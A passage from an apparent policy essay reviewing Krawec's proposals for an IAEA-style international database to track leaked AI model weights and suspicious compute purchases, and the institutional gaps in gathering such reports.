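None of these sources covers the leaked copy, the top route in the worked ranking. Cloud companies might recognise a stolen model on their machines, and police or intelligence agencies might see one for sale, but they have no common place to report it. Krawec's most practical proposal, an AI version of a database run by the IAEA, could fill part of this gap. The IAEA's database collects public nuclear information twice a day, tags it by country and facility, and passes it to analysts, who spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company, and could include reports of leaked weights. Krawec rates wider voluntary reporting by developers as moderately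 feasible, but gives a low rating to an inventory of the hardware in every data centre, because no international body has the authority to demand one.

The last step has a similar problem. A developer may see a suspicious group of accounts, a cloud company may see the same people renting chips, and a bank may see the payments. Any one of these observations could come from an ordinary start-up. The IAEA would have one team compare them all, but for AI models no organisation has the right to collect all three.
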